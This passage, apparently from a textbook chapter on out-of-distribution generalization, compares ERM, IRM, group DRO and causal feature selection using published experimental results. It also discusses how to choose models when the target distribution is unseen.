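| Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| IRM | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ERM has the lowest error of the three up to $s = 2.4$, group DRO between 2.4 and 7, and IRM above 7. Under moderate shifts, a model that relies less on the blood test does better than one that ignores it.

### The cost of invariance in text classification

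Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured the cost and benefit of IRM on text. They used three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. In each task, they created a spurious correlation in three ways. The correlation was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and it reversed in the OOD test.

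In all nine experiments, IRM had lower ID accuracy than ERM, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and higher OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. One of the film experiments had both the smallest ID loss, from 81.2% to 79.0%, and the largest OOD gain, from 14.7% to 72.8%. The largest ID loss was in one of the news experiments, where OOD accuracy rose by 45.5 points.

The experiments suit IRM because the training environments reveal exactly the correlation that later reverses. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments identical, IRM had no advantage over ERM. They trained only a linear classifier on features from DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters they kept fixed. Training a whole network could give different results, because the network would have more ways to satisfy the penalty without becoming invariant.

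They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test environment. Across ten pairs of professions, OOD accuracy averaged 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM reached only 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

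In another experiment, they added actors' names to film reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with no added name, with a name that matched the review's verdict, and with a name that contradicted it.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| From the training distribution | 75.5% | 73.3% |
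| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the verdict | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy varied much less with the added name than ERM's did, but it was 4.3 points lower than ERM's when there was no added name. So IRM stopped using the misleading names, but it also lost some ability to judge the rest of the review. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 10$) gave slightly higher accuracy than ERM over the three OOD conditions combined (74.5% versus 73.9%), while $\lambda = 100$ gave only 70.4%. However, the weaker penalty removed only about a fifth of the drop that a contradictory name caused.

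### Does tuned ERM do just as well?

IRM and group DRO do well in experiments where researchers know which correlation will change. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests whether specialised methods also help on standard benchmarks, most of which were not built around one known spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

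When they chose settings using validation data from the training environments, ERM had an average OOD accuracy of 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the average features and their correlations similar across environments, had 67.2%. IRM had 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. (Group DRO used whole environments as groups here, so it had less information about spurious features than on Waterbirds.)

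Their ERM also beat the best published results they knew of on four of the datasets. On PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. Some of the gains people had credited to new methods could therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline. The earlier methods may still be useful, since the same improvements could help them too.

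A possible reply is that these benchmarks contain too few harmful correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues made this argument about benchmarks on which ID and OOD accuracy rise together. The coloured digits are the one dataset of the seven where the relation between a known feature and the label reverses, and there IRM did much better than ERM under one way of choosing settings:

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, ERM / IRM | Average of all seven datasets, ERM / IRM |
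|---|---|---|
| Validation data from all the training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| A training environment left out of training | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| Validation data from the hidden environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

IRM's small lead in the bottom right comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%. IRM leads on the coloured digits only when the researcher can tune on labelled data from the target environment, and that data isn't available when the distribution is unseen.

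### Do causal features help on real tables of data?

Another way to avoid unstable correlations is to choose the features by hand. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tried this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with interpretable columns, so the researchers could use existing research to decide which features cause the outcome.

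The strict selection contained only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect. The broader selection contained features that plausibly affect the outcome. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were in the strict selection: sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. The broader selection had 17, including obesity and diet, which diabetes can also influence. High blood pressure was in neither, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

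Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each selection, tuned them on ID validation data, and tested them in another environment, such as a different racial group for the diabetes task. On all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained only on causal features, both in and out of distribution. The broader causal selection also did better than the strict one. The drop in accuracy after the shift was no smaller for causal models. Adding consequences of the outcome to the strict selection improved OOD accuracy, although the causal argument gives reason to expect such features to be less reliable. IRM and similar methods, which could be run only on tasks with enough training environments, typically did about as well as ordinary models trained on the causal selections.

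The selections may have left out important causes. For predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, the strict selection kept only 5 of 7,491 features, so its loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Leaving out a cause can also make the relation between the remaining features and the outcome vary between settings. If age affects how severe a poisoning is and the data omit age, the relation between dose and severity will differ between a children's hospital and a nursing home. Nastl and Hardt checked that moving a single feature into or out of a selection did not change their findings, but this check can't show that the selections contained every important cause.

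The shifts may also have been too mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, as in the poisoning example, causal features had the best OOD accuracy only when the shift was strong.

The theory's guarantee also differs from what Nastl and Hardt measured. In theory, the causal model has the lowest worst-case risk over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce, provided the data contain all the direct causes and the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same. Such a model can still do worse than its rivals in 16 particular environments. Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict only the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself. They think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods succeed. That seems fair if the aim is better accuracy under typical shifts, but results from 16 moderate shifts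 are weaker evidence for someone who must prepare for an extreme one.

### Different shifts need different constraints

A method may enforce a different invariance from the one a shift requires. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) shows that no single invariance constraint suits all shifts, because the right one depends on how the spurious feature, the label and the environment are related.

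Some methods, including CORAL, try to give features the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier weather station example, altitude would fail this requirement because Switzerland has more high stations than Austria, even though altitude has the same effect on temperature in both countries. IRM would keep altitude, because it requires only that the label have the same relation to the features in every environment.

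The IRM constraint is wrong for the coughing patients. Coughing became a weaker sign of infection as infections became rarer, so IRM would treat it as unstable. The rates of coughing among infected and uninfected patients did not change, so a constraint on those rates would keep coughing as a predictor. This is why Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions of genres equal across environments when they tested IRM on film plots.

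Choosing a constraint therefore requires some knowledge of what will change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method in their comparison assumes an invariance that nobody can test in advance. Even ERM assumes that the distribution will stay the same.

### Choosing a model for an unseen distribution

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat choosing among trained models as part of the learning problem, and they call a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings.

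Validation data from the training environments are the easiest to get. Using them to choose a model means picking the one with the highest ID accuracy, which is sensible if ID and OOD accuracy rise together. But this also selects for spurious features whenever they improve ID accuracy, so it is a poor way to set the strength of a penalty like IRM's, which is meant to give up some of that accuracy.

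A researcher can instead leave out one training environment at a time, test on it, and pick the settings with the best average result. This assumes the target comes from the same population of environments as the training data. The estimate is poor when there are few environments. The coloured digits have only three, so after hiding the target and leaving out another, only one remains for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare. On the seven datasets, choosing settings this way gave every method lower average accuracy than choosing them with ordinary validation data.

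Labelled data from the target distribution are best for choosing between models, and a small sample can be enough to detect a large difference. With 400 labelled examples, a 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 80% extends about four points either way. In the benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, choosing settings with target data raised average accuracy by about two points. If the candidates include a broadly pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, an average of their weights is also worth testing.

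Often only unlabelled target data are available. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated OOD accuracy from how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that when networks' ID and OOD accuracies lie on a line on the probit scale, their ID and OOD rates of agreement lie on nearly the same line.

For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 88.5%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of about 1 and an offset of about −0.4. A network with 97% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy of about 92%.

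The method can fail when networks share a spurious feature. If every network labels a gull in a forest as a landbird because of the trees, they all agree on the wrong label. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD accuracy without labels, finds that such estimates are inaccurate on subgroup shifts with strong spurious correlations. They are therefore least reliable where ID accuracy is also most misleading.

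### One choice under different beliefs

Grunenwald and colleagues' film reviews show how the choice between two models depends on the expected shift. Suppose a company is choosing between the ERM model and the IRM model with $\lambda = 100$. It thinks there is a probability $p$ that every future review will contain an added name that contradicts the verdict. Otherwise, either no review will contain an added name, or every review will contain one that agrees with the verdict. The table gives ERM's expected accuracy, followed by IRM's.

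| Probability $p$ of contradictory names | Otherwise no names | Otherwise names that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **75.9%** / 71.6% | **87.0%** / 72.6% |
| 20% | **72.2%** / 70.7% | **81.1%** / 71.5% |
| 40% | 68.5% / **69.8%** | **75.2%** / 70.4% |
| 80% | 61.1% / **68.0%** | 63.3% / **68.2%** |
| 100% | 57.4% / **67.1%** | 57.4% / **67.1%** |

If the alternative is no names, IRM has the higher expected accuracy once $p$ exceeds 31%. If the alternative is names that agree, $p$ must exceed 60%, because ERM then gains so much from using them. IRM can therefore be the worse choice even when a harmful shift is more likely than not.

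A company that needs at least 65% accuracy even in the worst case should choose IRM for any $p$ above zero, since ERM can fall to 57.4%. A shift that affects only some reviews does less harm. If 5% of reviews contain a contradictory name and the rest contain none, ERM scores 75.0% and IRM 71.4%.

The company may be able to choose between the models without labels. It can count how many new reviews contain one of the names, but not how many of those names are misleading. If fewer than 31% of reviews contain one, ERM is more accurate even if every name contradicts the verdict.
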